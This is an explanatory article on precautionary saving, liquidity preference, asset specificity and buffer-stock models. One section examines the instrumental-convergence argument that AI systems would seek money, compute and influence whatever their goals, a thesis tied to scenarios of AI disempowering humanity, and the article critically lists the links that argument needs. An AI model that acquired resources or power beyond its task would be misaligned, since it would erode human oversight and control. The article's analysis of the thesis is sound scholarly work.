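# Precautionary saving, liquidity preference and the demand for general-purpose resources under uncertainty

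## Why an uncertain future might make money more attractive than tools

Economists have several explanations for why people and firms that are unsure of the future prefer to hold money, or other resources with many uses, rather than resources with one use. Some concern saving, some concern money as a safe asset, and others concern the timing of investments or the danger of depending on a single customer. Since about 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have made the related argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire things like money, computing power and influence. Authors in the two fields share much of their vocabulary ("uncertainty", "options", "resources") but often mean different things by it.

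A small manufacturer with $100,000 in the bank could leave it there for a year or buy a machine that moulds one model of toy. The toy has a 50% chance of selling. If it sells, the owner would have $196,000 at the end of the year. If it fails, the owner would sell the machine for, say, $36,000. Buying the machine would therefore leave the owner with $116,000 on average, $16,000 more than keeping the cash.

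Many sensible owners would still hesitate, for different reasons. One could not bear to lose $64,000. Another has rent due in June and no bank willing to lend. A third expects to learn by spring which toys children want this year, and would like to have the money available then. A fourth worries that the only shop stocking the toy will force down the toy's price once the machine is installed. Cash helps in each case, but in different ways, and an owner can have any one of these reasons without the others.

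### General-purpose resources and specific assets

Cash is the standard example of a general-purpose resource, one that can serve many different ends, directly or by exchange, at little cost. The toy machine is a specific asset, one worth much less in its next best use, or with another partner, than in its present use. The economist Oliver Williamson, who built a theory of firms and contracts on this distinction, described specific assets in his 2009 Nobel lecture as those that owners cannot move to other uses and users without losing productive value. A machine can be hard to move in this way because it makes only one thing, or because only one customer wants what it makes.

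Some business assets are more general-purpose than others, and one way to measure this is to compare their resale value with their book value, which is cost less depreciation. American firms that reorganise under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code must estimate what their assets would sell for if they closed down. *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* (Kermani and Ma, 2022) compares these estimates from 2000 to 2018 with book value. In the average industry, plant and equipment would recover 35% of book value. This ranges from over 60% in transportation services to less than 10% in personal services. Inventory would recover 44% on average, with car dealers near 90% and restaurants below 20%. Assets recover less when they are hard to transport, built to order or quick to wear out, and these three attributes account for nearly 40% of the differences between industries in recovery rates for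 plant and equipment.

Even these numbers may understate how specific the assets are. They compare resale value with cost, but the definition above compares resale value with the asset's value in its current use, and a machine in an operating business is often worth more than it cost.

A second measure of generality is how many things an owner can do with an asset without selling it. According to Klein (2007), in *Plasticity and Asset Specificity*, the economists Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward called this range of uses "plasticity". An asset can have high plasticity but low resale value. For example, the owner of a well-equipped repair shop at a remote mine can mend almost anything on the site, but could sell the shop for very little. Whether the shop counts as a general-purpose resource depends on whether its owner's goals lie at the mine.

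### Expected utility, risk aversion and spread

To say how much an owner should mind the chance of failure, economists mostly use expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing means to given ends. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, a probability function gives each outcome a likelihood, and the theory recommends the option with the highest probability-weighted average of utility. (The encyclopedia also lists risk aversion among four challenges to the theory, since some philosophers doubt that a utility function can express every reasonable attitude to risk.)

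Suppose the owner's utility is the square root of wealth in thousands of dollars. Cash gives a utility of √100 = 10, and the machine gives an expected utility of ½√196 + ½√36 = ½(14) + ½(6) = 10. The owner is indifferent between them, although the machine earns $16,000 more on average. The owner is risk-averse, which means they would prefer a sure $116,000 to a gamble with an average of $116,000. In expected utility theory, a risk-averse person has a concave utility function, one whose graph flattens as wealth rises.

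Marginal utility is the utility that one more unit of wealth adds. For this owner, an extra $1,000 adds about 0.083 after the toy has failed and about 0.036 after it has sold, so the same money is worth more than twice as much in the bad year. A reserve is useful because it provides money when marginal utility is high. Whether a risk-averse owner saves more when facing more risk also depends on prudence, a property that concerns how marginal utility changes with wealth.

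The owner's choice now depends heavily on resale value. If the failed machine sells for $64,000, roughly in line with the recovery rate in transportation, the expected utility of buying it rises to ½(14) + ½(8) = 11 and the owner buys. If it sells for $9,000, as equipment in personal services might, expected utility falls to 8.5 and the owner keeps the cash, even though the machine is still worth $2,500 more than the cash on average.

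In this comparison, however, a better resale price makes the machine both less risky and worth more on average. To isolate the effect of risk, economists use a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes a quantity riskier without changing its average. If the machine leaves its owner with $216,000 or $16,000 instead of $196,000 or $36,000, the average is still $116,000, but expected utility drops from 10 to about 9.35, and the owner who was indifferent now prefers cash.

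Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that three definitions of when one gamble is riskier than another with the same average are equivalent. Under the first, the riskier gamble equals the safer one plus noise that averages zero at every outcome. Under the second, repeatedly moving probability from the middle of the safer gamble to its tails produces the riskier one, at least approximately. Under the third, no risk-averse person prefers the riskier gamble. Comparing variances, the usual statistical measure of spread, gives a different ranking. Suppose one gamble pays $80,000 or $120,000 with equal chances, and another pays nothing one time in a hundred and about $101,000 otherwise. Both average $100,000, and the second has the smaller variance. Yet an owner who needs $50,000 to stay in business, and has no use for more, is safe with the first gamble and faces a 1% chance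 of ruin with the second.

Firms seem to invest more cautiously when their assets are specialized. Kermani and Ma found that uncertainty reduces investment in plant and equipment more in industries with lower resale values, and they estimate that the effect would disappear if owners could recover the full value. For plant and equipment, that estimate is an extrapolation, because even in the industry with the highest average recovery, owners get back only somewhat over 60% of the value. The pattern need not come from risk aversion, since even an owner who is indifferent to risk can gain by waiting if a mistaken purchase is expensive to undo and better information is coming.

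### Whose uncertainty, and about what

The word "uncertainty" has several meanings in this literature. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, follows the convention that "risk" means choice with known probabilities, or probabilities that the chooser treats as known, and "uncertainty" means choice without them. Many economists are less strict, and Rothschild and Stiglitz use "riskier" and "more uncertain" as synonyms. For the argument about money and tools, it matters more who is uncertain, and about what.

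An agent may know exactly what it wants and still be uncertain about the world. A toy manufacturer, for example, wants profit but does not know whether its toy will sell. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) gives the example of two people taking a bus to the airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, the one with money can still catch the plane. The traveller's goal stays the same, and the money is valuable because it lets them change the plan. Levinstein and Rushing call this advantage goal-robust power, meaning the ability to achieve one's goal across varying circumstances.

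An agent may also be uncertain about what it will want later. The manufacturer, for example, might suspect that it will lose interest in the toy business by next year. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices among sets of options from which the chooser will later pick one item, as when a diner books a restaurant today and orders tomorrow. A diner who is sure of wanting fish gains nothing from a menu that adds steak. It is harder to explain why a diner would strictly prefer a menu with both dishes to a fish-only menu and also to a steak-only menu. Kreps proved that a chooser with preferences of this kind behaves as if uncertain about future tastes. The theorem describes a pattern of choice and does not establish what the diner is actually thinking.

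An observer may be uncertain about what an agent wants even when the agent has no doubts. Imagine ten manufacturers, each of whom has chosen a different machine and knows it will be profitable. An outsider guessing which machine a particular manufacturer wants will be right one time in ten, but can predict with some confidence that all ten would like another $100,000, because money can buy any of the machines. Levinstein and Rushing call this kind of advantage goal-agnostic power, and they stress that its probabilities reflect the observer's uncertainty.

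Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models this last situation formally. Tarsney draws an agent's utility function at random, to represent an outside observer's ignorance of the agent's goals, and asks which options the agent would probably choose. The agents may face chance events, but they are certain that their own utilities will not change.

Economists writing on saving, money and investment mostly study an agent's own uncertainty about the world or its later wants. Many arguments about AI start from an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goals, and conclusions about one kind of uncertainty do not automatically apply to the other. For example, none of the ten manufacturers has a reason to keep a reserve, and each would take the $100,000 and spend it the same day on a machine with one use. An observer who does not know an agent's goals can therefore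 have grounds to predict that it will try to get money, without having any to predict whether it will keep the money.

Levinstein and Rushing argue that a capable AI system's own uncertainty about the world makes it plausible that the system would set itself up for success. They then use the observer's uncertainty to guess which resources the system would find useful for doing so.

### The claim about AI systems

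Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies "present unless explicitly counteracted", including drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the leading statement of the thesis from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. The usual candidates are self-preservation, information and resources. Tarsney groups most of these under power, meaning the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions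 over outcomes, and gives money, energy and compute (computing power) as examples of all-purpose resources that might increase it. Researchers dispute how much the formal results on power establish, and Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, is among the sceptics who have tested the thesis using decision theory.

Combining the economics with instrumental convergence suggests a stronger claim. An AI system acting in the world will face an uncertain future, and uncertainty raises the demand for general-purpose resources such as money, compute and influence over people. Uncertainty therefore supports the prediction that capable AI systems would acquire these resources, whatever their other goals. The claim is attractive partly because it seems to require so little information about the system's goals, but it depends on each of the following links in the argument.

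1. The system has goals and plans for them over time, in a way that models of choice under uncertainty describe reasonably well.
2. The system is itself uncertain about something that bears on those goals, either in the world or in what it will want later. An observer's doubts about the system do not supply this link.
3. The uncertainty gives the system a reason to prepare by holding or gathering resources. The reason might be prudence, a limit on borrowing, the safety of money, the value of waiting for information, or the danger of depending on one partner, and each of these has its own conditions.
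4. Money, compute and influence are general enough, for the system's particular ends, that the preparation would take the form of acquiring them.
5. The resources are worth what it costs to get and keep them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a limited result on this point: adding options cannot lower the best expected value an agent can attain, provided that the old options remain available, keep their values and cost nothing extra. Actual acquisition takes time, may change the environment and may provoke a response from others.
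6. The system would act on its reason to acquire the resources, given everything else it cares about. Thorstad separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it, and offers a homely case. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, and it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no prospect of being caught.
7. The system would want enough of the resources to matter. A modest reserve would satisfy the bare prediction that AI systems acquire money and compute. Arguments that AI threatens humanity's survival need far more, and Thorstad states the requirement explicitly: many intelligent agents would have to pursue such things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

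## Prudence: when income risk makes an agent save more

A risk-averse owner would pay to get rid of a risk, but there may be nobody willing to take it. The owner can then prepare for the risk by spending less this year. *The theory of precautionary saving* (Baiardi, Magnani and Menegatti, 2019) credits Leland's *Saving and Uncertainty* (1968) as the first paper to show that risk aversion is not enough to make an owner do this. The owner must also be prudent.

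Precautionary saving is the extra saving people do when their future income becomes riskier but its average stays the same. The definition holds the average fixed because people also save more when they expect to be poorer, even if their future income is certain.

### The two-period model

The standard model has two periods, such as this year and next. A person consumes c this year and saves the rest. Let w be everything they own and earn this year plus the average of next year's income, and let y be the risky part of next year's income, which averages zero. With no interest, the person chooses c to maximise

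u(c) + E v(w − c + y),

where u is the utility of this year's consumption, v is the utility of next year's, and E means the average over the possible values of y. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, uses this version. Kimball assumes that people can borrow against any income they are certain to receive. A tighter limit on borrowing is a separate reason to save.

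At the best choice of c, the person gains nothing by moving another dollar from one year to the other. In symbols,

u′(c) = E v′(w − c + y),

where u′ and v′ are marginal utilities. The risk appears only on the right-hand side, so it changes saving only if it changes the average marginal utility of next year's consumption.

Whether income risk increases saving depends on the shape of v′. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) over a risky quantity is higher than the function's value at the average. If v′ is convex, a bad year raises marginal utility by more than an equally good year lowers it, so risk raises E v′. A dollar saved is then worth more than a dollar spent, and the person cuts c. As c falls, u′(c) rises and E v′ falls until the two are equal again. If v′ is linear, the good and bad years cancel out and saving stays the same. If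 v′ is concave, the person saves less.

A person is risk-averse if the second derivative of v is negative, and saves more in response to income risk if the third derivative is positive. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (Sandmo, 1970) uses a more general utility function, in which this year's consumption can affect how much a person enjoys next year's. In that model, income risk raises saving if people become more willing to take risks with next year's consumption as they shift consumption from this year to the next.

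### Three savers with the same risk

Suppose a person earns 100 this year and will earn either 50 or 150 next year, with equal odds. Savings earn no interest, and the person cares equally about both years, so u and v are the same function. If next year's income were certain to be 100, they would save nothing. Anything they save, s, is therefore precautionary.

With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/c, and the condition for the best choice is

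1/(100 − s) = ½ × 1/(50 + s) + ½ × 1/(150 + s).

Multiplying out gives s² + 100s − 1,250 = 0, so s is about 11.2.

The second saver has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means that their attitude to a given gamble does not change with wealth. The utility function is −e^(−ac), and here the coefficient a is 0.01. Marginal utility is proportional to e^(−0.01c), so the condition is

e^(−0.01(100 − s)) = ½e^(−0.01(50 + s)) + ½e^(−0.01(150 + s)).

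Dividing both sides by e^(−0.01(100 + s)) leaves e^(0.02s) = ½(e^0.5 + e^−0.5), which is about 1.128. This gives s = 50 × ln 1.128, or about 6.0.

The third saver has quadratic utility, 200c − c²/2, for consumption up to 200. Marginal utility is 200 − c, a straight line. The condition becomes 100 + s = 100 − s, so the saver saves nothing.

The quadratic saver still dislikes the risk. If they could adjust their saving afterwards, all three savers would give up nearly the same amount of next year's income to replace the gamble with a certain 100.

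| | Logarithmic | CARA | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most they would pay next year to remove the risk | 12.2 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Precautionary saving | 11.2 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Certain loss of next year's income that would cause the same saving | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0 |

Someone selling insurance could hardly tell these people apart, but a bank could.

The logarithmic and CARA savers also differ in how they respond to wealth. If both earn 900 more in each year, with the same risk of plus or minus 50, the logarithmic saver puts aside only about 1.2. The CARA saver still puts aside 6.0, because wealth cancels out of the equation above. (Some researchers have proposed training AI systems towards CARA.)

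### Disliking a risk and preparing for it

Kimball used the word "prudence" to suggest the tendency to "prepare and forearm oneself" against uncertainty. Risk aversion is how much a person dislikes uncertainty and would avoid it if they could. The usual measure of risk aversion is −v″/v′. Kimball's measure of absolute prudence is −v‴/v″, which is the same formula with −v′ in place of v. For the savers above, absolute prudence is 2/c with logarithmic utility, 0.01 at every level of consumption with CARA utility, and zero with quadratic utility.

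The last row of the table shows the precautionary premium, the sure loss of future resources that would change saving as much as the risk does. If x is average consumption next year, the premium ψ solves

v′(x − ψ) = E v′(x + y).

For a small risk with variance σ², the left side is roughly v′(x) − ψv″(x) and the right side is roughly v′(x) + ½σ²v‴(x). Setting them equal gives

ψ ≈ (−v‴/v″) × σ²/2,

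or prudence times half the variance. The variance in the example is 2,500, so the rule predicts a premium of 0.01 × 1,250 = 12.5 for the CARA saver, against an exact value of 12.0. For the logarithmic saver, whose average consumption next year is 111.2, it gives 22.5, which is exactly right. Both savers want to spread a loss evenly over the two years, so each saves half of their premium.

The rule is an approximation, but Kimball showed that the ranking holds for large risks too. If one person is more prudent than another at every level of consumption, any income risk will give the more prudent one the larger precautionary premium.

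Economists usually assume that people become less averse to a given gamble as they get richer, because richer people tend to put more money into risky assets. Kimball proved that under this assumption prudence is greater than risk aversion. As a result, buying full insurance makes people spend more today, even at the highest price they would accept. In the example, the logarithmic saver spends 88.8 this year without insurance and 93.9 after paying 12.2 for it. The CARA saver spends 94.0 either way. The quadratic saver, who had set nothing aside, cuts spending from 100 to 93.9 to help pay for the policy.

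Quadratic utility is an odd case because the saver wants nothing beyond a consumption of 200. Baiardi and colleagues report a result by Menegatti (2001) that helps explain why this limit matters for prudence. Suppose a person is risk-averse, always wants more however much they have, and has a utility function whose third derivative never changes sign. If the third derivative were zero or negative, marginal utility would fall at a constant or increasing rate and eventually reach zero. The person would then stop wanting more, which contradicts the assumption. The third derivative must therefore be positive, which makes the person prudent. An agent whose goals can be completely satisfied, however, may be risk-averse without being prudent.

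### When the savings themselves are at risk

In the cases so far, income was risky and savings were safe. Sandmo compared two older remarks that seem to contradict each other. Kenneth Boulding expected a man with an uncertain job to save more than a man with a safe one. Alfred Marshall blamed the "thriftlessness of early times" on insecurity. He thought peasants who saw a neighbour's savings taken by force learned to enjoy what they had while they could.

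Boulding was writing about risk to income, and Marshall about risk to savings. When only income is risky, each dollar saved adds a dollar to next year's consumption whatever happens, but when the return on savings is risky, saving more also means having more to lose. Sandmo separated two effects of return risk. It makes saving less attractive, which pushes people to consume now, but it also makes a very poor future possible, which pushes them to save. Marshall's remark describes only the first effect.

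The balance can be worked out exactly for people with constant relative risk aversion, whose attitude to gambling a given fraction of their wealth does not change as they get richer. Their marginal utility is c^(−γ), where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1. Suppose they have 100 this year and no income next year, and that each dollar saved turns into R dollars. The condition for the best choice is

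(100 − s)^(−γ) = E[R × (Rs)^(−γ)] = s^(−γ) × E[R^(1−γ)].

If γ is above one, R^(1−γ) is a convex function of R, so by Jensen's inequality risk raises its average and saving goes up. If γ is between zero and one, the function is concave, so risk lowers its average and saving goes down. At γ = 1 the function is constant, so risk leaves saving unchanged.

Let R be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal odds. A person with γ = 2 saves 53.6, compared with 50 if R were certain to be 1. A person with γ = ½ saves 48.3, and the logarithmic saver still saves 50. All three are prudent and would save more if the risk were to their income instead.

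Many households face risk to both their income and the return on their savings. Baiardi and colleagues show that a prudent household will still save more if returns are sufficiently high when income is low. An employee who keeps all their savings in their employer's shares is likely to face low returns when their income is low, since they could lose both their job and their savings in a bad year for the firm. Prudence is therefore a reason to hold a reserve only if the reserve is likely to be available in a bad year. Money in a bank usually is, but money that a stronger neighbour can take may not be.

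### Attitudes to risk and attitudes to timing

In these models, the curvature of the utility function determines both how much a person minds uncertainty about their consumption in a given year and how much they mind consuming more this year than next. But a person could mind one a lot and the other very little.

Kimball and Weil (2003), in *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities*, separate them. They first use one function, v, to find the certainty equivalent of next year's consumption, which is the sure amount the person would accept in its place. They then use a second function to weigh that amount against this year's consumption. With constant relative risk aversion, prudence times consumption (relative prudence) becomes approximately

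γ × (1 + e),

where e is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, or how readily the person moves consumption between years when the reward for saving changes. In ordinary expected utility e must equal 1/γ, so relative prudence is γ + 1, which is 2 for the logarithmic saver. For a given γ, people who are more flexible about timing have a stronger precautionary motive.

At the opposite extreme, imagine people who insist on consuming exactly as much this year as their certainty equivalent for next year. Facing an income of 50 or 150, the logarithmic saver would save 6.25 instead of 11.2, and the quadratic saver would save 6.25 instead of nothing. The risk lowers next year's certainty equivalent, so they save until the two years are equal again. The CARA saver would still save 6.0, and Kimball and Weil prove that under CARA the precautionary premium equals the risk premium whatever the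 saver's attitude to timing.

The claim that risk aversion does not by itself cause saving therefore depends on expected utility, which links attitudes to risk with attitudes to substitution over time. Kimball and Weil point out that quadratic risk preferences generally do affect saving once the two are separated.

The condition for risky returns also depends on timing. Selden and Wei (2024), in *Precautionary Saving and Capital Risk*, study people who can divide their savings between a safe asset and a risky one, and who have constant relative risk aversion and a constant elasticity of substitution between periods. When the risky asset becomes riskier in the sense they define, these people save more if and only if the elasticity is below one. Greater risk affects them like a cut in a riskless interest rate. Saving earns less, which discourages it, but reaching the same standard of living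 next year takes more of it. Under expected utility, the elasticity is below one exactly when γ is above one, so Sandmo's example could not show which of the two mattered.

Selden and Wei also find that greater investment risk can reduce demand for the safe asset. People move some of their savings from the risky asset into the safe one, but if their elasticity is above one, they also save less in total, and the drop in saving can outweigh the shift.

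### Insurance and other ways to prepare

In the basic model, people can prepare for income risk only by saving. Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*, argue that prudence is neither necessary nor sufficient for precautionary saving once people can also trade other assets.

In one example, a person with quadratic utility, and therefore no prudence, earns 4 this year and either 4 + ε or 4 − ε next year. A risk-neutral partner will buy claims that each pay 1 in the good year, at the fair price of ½. The person sells 2ε of these claims and stores the proceeds, ε, so their safe savings grow with the risk. In a second example, a person with logarithmic utility buys claims that pay out in the bad year, and their safe savings shrink as the risk grows.

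These examples weaken Leland's result less than they seem to, because it applies to risk that people cannot trade away. The person consumes 4 this year in the first example and 7 in the second, whatever the size of the risk. Both have bought full insurance at a fair price and changed the form in which they hold their wealth.

In the examples, a specialised resource protects against the bad year better than money does. A claim that pays only in that year, bought at the fair price, delivers twice as much then as the same amount held in cash. Prudence makes resources in bad times more valuable, and it gives people a reason to hold general-purpose resources when they cannot tell which bad event to insure against or cannot find anyone to sell the insurance.

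Ventura and Horioka also consider risks with only a downside, such as unemployment or illness. These lower average income, so any risk-averse person in the two-period model saves more. If the quadratic saver above expects 50 or 100 next year instead of 50 or 150, they save 12.5, the same as if they were certain of 75. A logarithmic saver would save about 15.9, of which only 3.4 is precautionary. Much of what people call saving for a rainy day may therefore be an ordinary response to lower expected income.

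Besides saving, people can respond to risk by making a loss less likely or less severe. Heinzel and Peter (2022), in *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, model a person who can do all three and find that the tools partly replace each other. In some of their simulations, greater income risk leads people to spend less on preventing losses because they are saving more.

Prudence is hard to infer from what households do. Heinzel and Peter list estimates of relative prudence from surveys and spending data, and these differ widely. The largest point estimate in Dynan (1993) was about 0.3, while Merrigan and Normandin (1996) found values between 1.8 and 2.3. Eisenhauer and Ventura (2003) used hypothetical choices and found values between 7.3 and 8.7. Logarithmic utility implies a relative prudence of 2. Heinzel and Peter suggest that part of the disagreement may come from studying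 one tool for managing risk at a time, though other economists have also criticised the statistical methods behind the low estimates.

### Prudence in the laboratory

Experiments can test for prudence more directly. Many use a design by Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2006), based on the idea that a prudent person would rather face an unavoidable risk when they are better off. Suppose a person will have either 50 or 100, with equal odds, and must also accept an even gamble of plus or minus 20 in one of the two cases. Attaching the gamble to the 50 gives four equally likely outcomes: 30, 70, 100 and 100. Attaching it to the 100 gives 50, 50, 80 and 120. Both options have the same average and variance, so someone with quadratic utility does not care which they get. A prudent person prefers the second. Saving has a similar effect, because it makes a person richer when they face next year's risk.

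Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2014), in *Higher Order Risk Attitudes, Demographics, and Financial Decisions*, gave choices of this kind to a large, demographically representative sample. In the working-paper version, which also covers students, they report that most decisions in both groups were prudent, and that more prudent people differed from less prudent people in their wealth, saving and borrowing outside the experiment.

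These lotteries are hard to understand, especially for children, and counting prudent choices does not measure how prudent someone is. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, used simpler questions with 658 pupils at four German schools, nearly all aged 10 to 18. Each pupil chose repeatedly between a sure payment and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. The first choice was between 70 "taler" for certain and an even chance of 0 or 140. If the pupil took the sure payment, the next sure payment was lower, and if they took the lottery, it was higher. Three such choices located the pupil's certainty equivalent for that lottery. Each pupil did this for six lotteries, making 18 choices, and knew that a computer might pick any one of their decisions to pay out in cash.

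Schneider and Sutter then reconstructed each pupil's utility function. They set the utility of 0 taler at 0 and of 140 taler at 1, so the certainty equivalent of the first lottery must have a utility of ½. The other lotteries supplied five more points. They fitted a smooth curve to the points, giving less weight to any that did not fit the pupil's general pattern, and calculated prudence from the curve's derivatives. They used v‴/v′ instead of Kimball's −v‴/v″ because Kimball's measure can have the wrong sign for people who enjoy risk.

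By this measure, 67% of the pupils were prudent and 70% were risk-averse. A cruder measure, which used only three certainty equivalents without fitting a curve, classed 88% as prudent. That figure is probably too high, because the measure includes a squared term that can never be negative and that random mistakes can inflate. Prudence and risk aversion were distinct but correlated (0.56). Pupils who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability were less risk-averse on average, but not significantly more or less prudent.

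The pupils also answered questions about their lives, and prudence was most strongly related to their answers about health. With risk aversion and other traits held constant, pupils whose prudence was one standard deviation higher scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on a scale of smartphone addiction and 0.15 lower on a broader index that included smoking and drinking. Risk aversion had almost no relation to either.

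The study is good evidence that prudence is common, but only modest evidence that it makes people save. The pupils answered questions such as how much of a €50 gift they would save. One standard deviation more prudence went with 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations more saving, depending on the measure. The lower estimate, from the more careful measure, is less than twice its standard error. The answers were also self-reported, and Schneider and Sutter note that teenagers have little experience of financial decisions.

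Some models predict that prudent people will spend less on preventing an immediate loss, because they would rather keep the resources in case they need them. More prudent pupils did report less short-term prevention, such as packing food for a journey, although this tests the theory only loosely. The questions on long-term prevention asked, among other things, whether pupils who did not yet know what they wanted to become tried to get good grades "to keep all possibilities open". More risk-averse pupils scored higher on these questions, but prudence made almost no difference.

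## Borrowing limits and buffer stocks: how much reserve is enough

The quadratic saver in the last section disliked risk but did not save more because of it. The two-year model left out the possibility that lenders will refuse loans in a bad year, which gives even a person with no prudence a reason to keep a reserve.

### A borrowing limit in place of prudence

The quadratic saver now has a third year. Income is 100 in the first year, 50 or 150 with equal odds in the second, and 100 for certain in the third. There is still no interest, the saver cares equally about all three years, and marginal utility is still 200 − c.

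Suppose first that the saver can borrow. After a bad second year, they borrow 25 against the third year's income and consume 75 in each of the last two years. After a good second year, they save 25 and consume 125 in each. Marginal utility in the second year is therefore 125 or 75, which averages 100. That is also the marginal utility of consuming 100 this year, so the saver saves nothing this year.

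Now suppose that nobody will lend. With savings of s, the saver can consume only 50 + s in a bad second year. In a good one they still spread their money evenly and consume 125 + s/2. The condition for the best choice becomes

200 − (100 − s) = ½(200 − 50 − s) + ½(200 − 125 − s/2),

which gives s = 12.5/1.75, or about 7.1. If the second year's income were certain to be 100, the saver would save nothing, with or without a lender. All of the 7.1 is therefore precautionary, and it takes both the risk and the borrowing limit to produce it.

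If the saver has less than 100 in the second year, they would like to borrow but cannot, so they spend every extra dollar. Above 100, they spend half of each extra dollar and save the other half for the third year. Their marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar that they spend, therefore drops from 1 to ½ at 100. As their money increases, marginal utility falls half as quickly above 100 as below it. This bend makes marginal utility convex, so Jensen's inequality applies just as it does to the curved marginal utility of a prudent saver.

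Carroll and Kimball (2001), in *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving*, proved that this happens with most of the utility functions economists use, including quadratic utility. A later paper with the same title gives a formula that separates the two sources of the motive. Let V(m) be the most utility a person can expect from now on if they have m to spend or save, and let c(m) be how much of it they consume. Carroll, Holm and Kimball (2020), in *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving*, write the prudence of V as

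−V‴/V″ = (−u‴/u″) × c′ − c″/c′,

where c′ is the marginal propensity to consume and c″ is the rate at which it changes as m rises. The first term depends on the person's tastes and is zero for the quadratic saver. The second is positive whenever people spend a smaller share of each extra dollar as they get richer. (At a sharp bend c″ does not exist, but the sudden drop in c′ has the same effect.)

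The limit matters only to people who are unsure whether they will run into it. If the quadratic saver began with an extra 75, they would carry 50 into the second year whether or not that year's income was risky, because even a bad year would leave them with 100 and no need for a loan. If they expected 30 or 70 in the second year, they would save 25, the same as if they were certain of 50, because they would want a loan either way. Carroll and Kimball think the mere possibility of meeting a limit may explain why many people in household surveys name precaution as their main reason for saving, although relatively few say they have ever been refused credit.

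People who are already prudent save more when they cannot borrow. In the three-year example, a saver with logarithmic utility puts aside 4.1 if a lender is available and 13.9 if not. But further limits and risks do not always strengthen the motive to save. Carroll and colleagues describe a retiree who has a guaranteed pension but cannot borrow against it. The retiree might spend all their savings and then live on the pension. If they also fear a large nursing-home bill, they may keep so much money that being unable to borrow no longer affects them.

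Convex marginal utility does not guarantee that riskier earnings raise saving over a whole working life. Suen (2011), in *Concave Consumption Function and Precautionary Wealth Accumulation*, shows that riskier earnings do raise saving if, at every age, people spend a smaller share of each extra dollar as they get richer. Constant relative risk aversion and constant absolute risk aversion both meet Suen's conditions for this spending pattern. Suen also constructs examples with convex marginal utility in which the conditions fail and more risk lowers total saving.

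### Impatience and a target for wealth

The buffer-stock model describes how people balance the desire for more security, which alone would keep them saving forever, against the desire to spend. The economist Angus Deaton introduced the term in 1991 for impatient people who cannot borrow and whose income fluctuates temporarily. *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints* (Carroll, 2001) gives a version of the model in which banks are willing to lend.

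Each household in the model has a "permanent" income, which is what it would earn in a year without good or bad luck. This grows by 3% a year. Actual income usually varies around it with a standard deviation of about 20%, but one year in 200 the household earns nothing. Carroll based these numbers on an American survey that follows the same families over many years.

The household is also impatient. It counts next year's utility at 0.96 of this year's, earns 4% interest, and expects its pay to rise. If its income were certain, it would spend more than it earned and repay the debt out of higher pay later. In symbols, it is impatient if

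(Rβ)^(1/γ) < G,

where R is one plus the interest rate, β is the weight on next year's utility, γ is relative risk aversion and G is one plus the growth rate of income. The left side is the rate at which the household would choose to let its consumption grow if nothing were uncertain. With γ = 2 it is 0.9992, well below the 1.03 on the right.

The household still chooses not to borrow, because consuming nothing is infinitely bad under this utility function, and a household in debt could face a year with no income and no savings. This risk has much the same effect as a bank's refusal to lend. Carroll and Kimball showed that as the chance of a year without income shrinks towards zero, the household's behaviour approaches that of one that cannot borrow at all.

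When the household has little wealth, a bad year would hurt so much that it saves despite its impatience. When it has a lot, another bad year is only a nuisance, and impatience wins. In between is a target. Let m be the household's cash on hand, meaning its wealth plus this year's income, divided by its permanent income. If income has only temporary shocks, the target solves

(m − c(m)) × R/G + 1 = m.

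The household carries over what it doesn't spend, m − c, earns interest on it, and receives an average income of 1, while growth in its pay makes the old savings smaller relative to that pay. Suppose the target for m is 1.4, where the household spends about 1.00 and carries over about 0.40. If a bad year leaves it with 1.2 and it cuts its spending by a third of the shortfall, it will start the next year with about 1.27 on average. If a good year leaves it with 1.6 and it raises its spending by a third of the excess, it will start the next year with about 1.53 on average.

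In Carroll's simulations, households hold an average of 0.43 years' income, or about five months' worth, and spend a third of any windfall. If their income were certain, they would spend about 4%. The size of the reserve depends heavily on impatience. Average wealth is 0.52 years' income if pay grows by 2% a year instead of 3%, and 2.26 years' income if pay does not grow.

Among American employees aged 25 to 50 in 1995, the median household had non-housing wealth equal to 0.29 years of income, while the mean was 1.02 years. A model of moderately impatient people therefore fits the middle of the distribution much better than the top. *Optimal Savings with Preference for Wealth* (2025) points out that richer households tend to save a larger share of their income, which standard models struggle to explain.

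*Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) gives conditions under which a target exists when income also has permanent shocks, such as the loss of a career. For γ above one, the following three conditions are sufficient, where ψ is the permanent shock, which averages 1, and p is the chance of a year without income.

- E[(Rβ)^(1/γ)/(Gψ)] < 1. The household is impatient even after allowing for the shocks to its permanent income.
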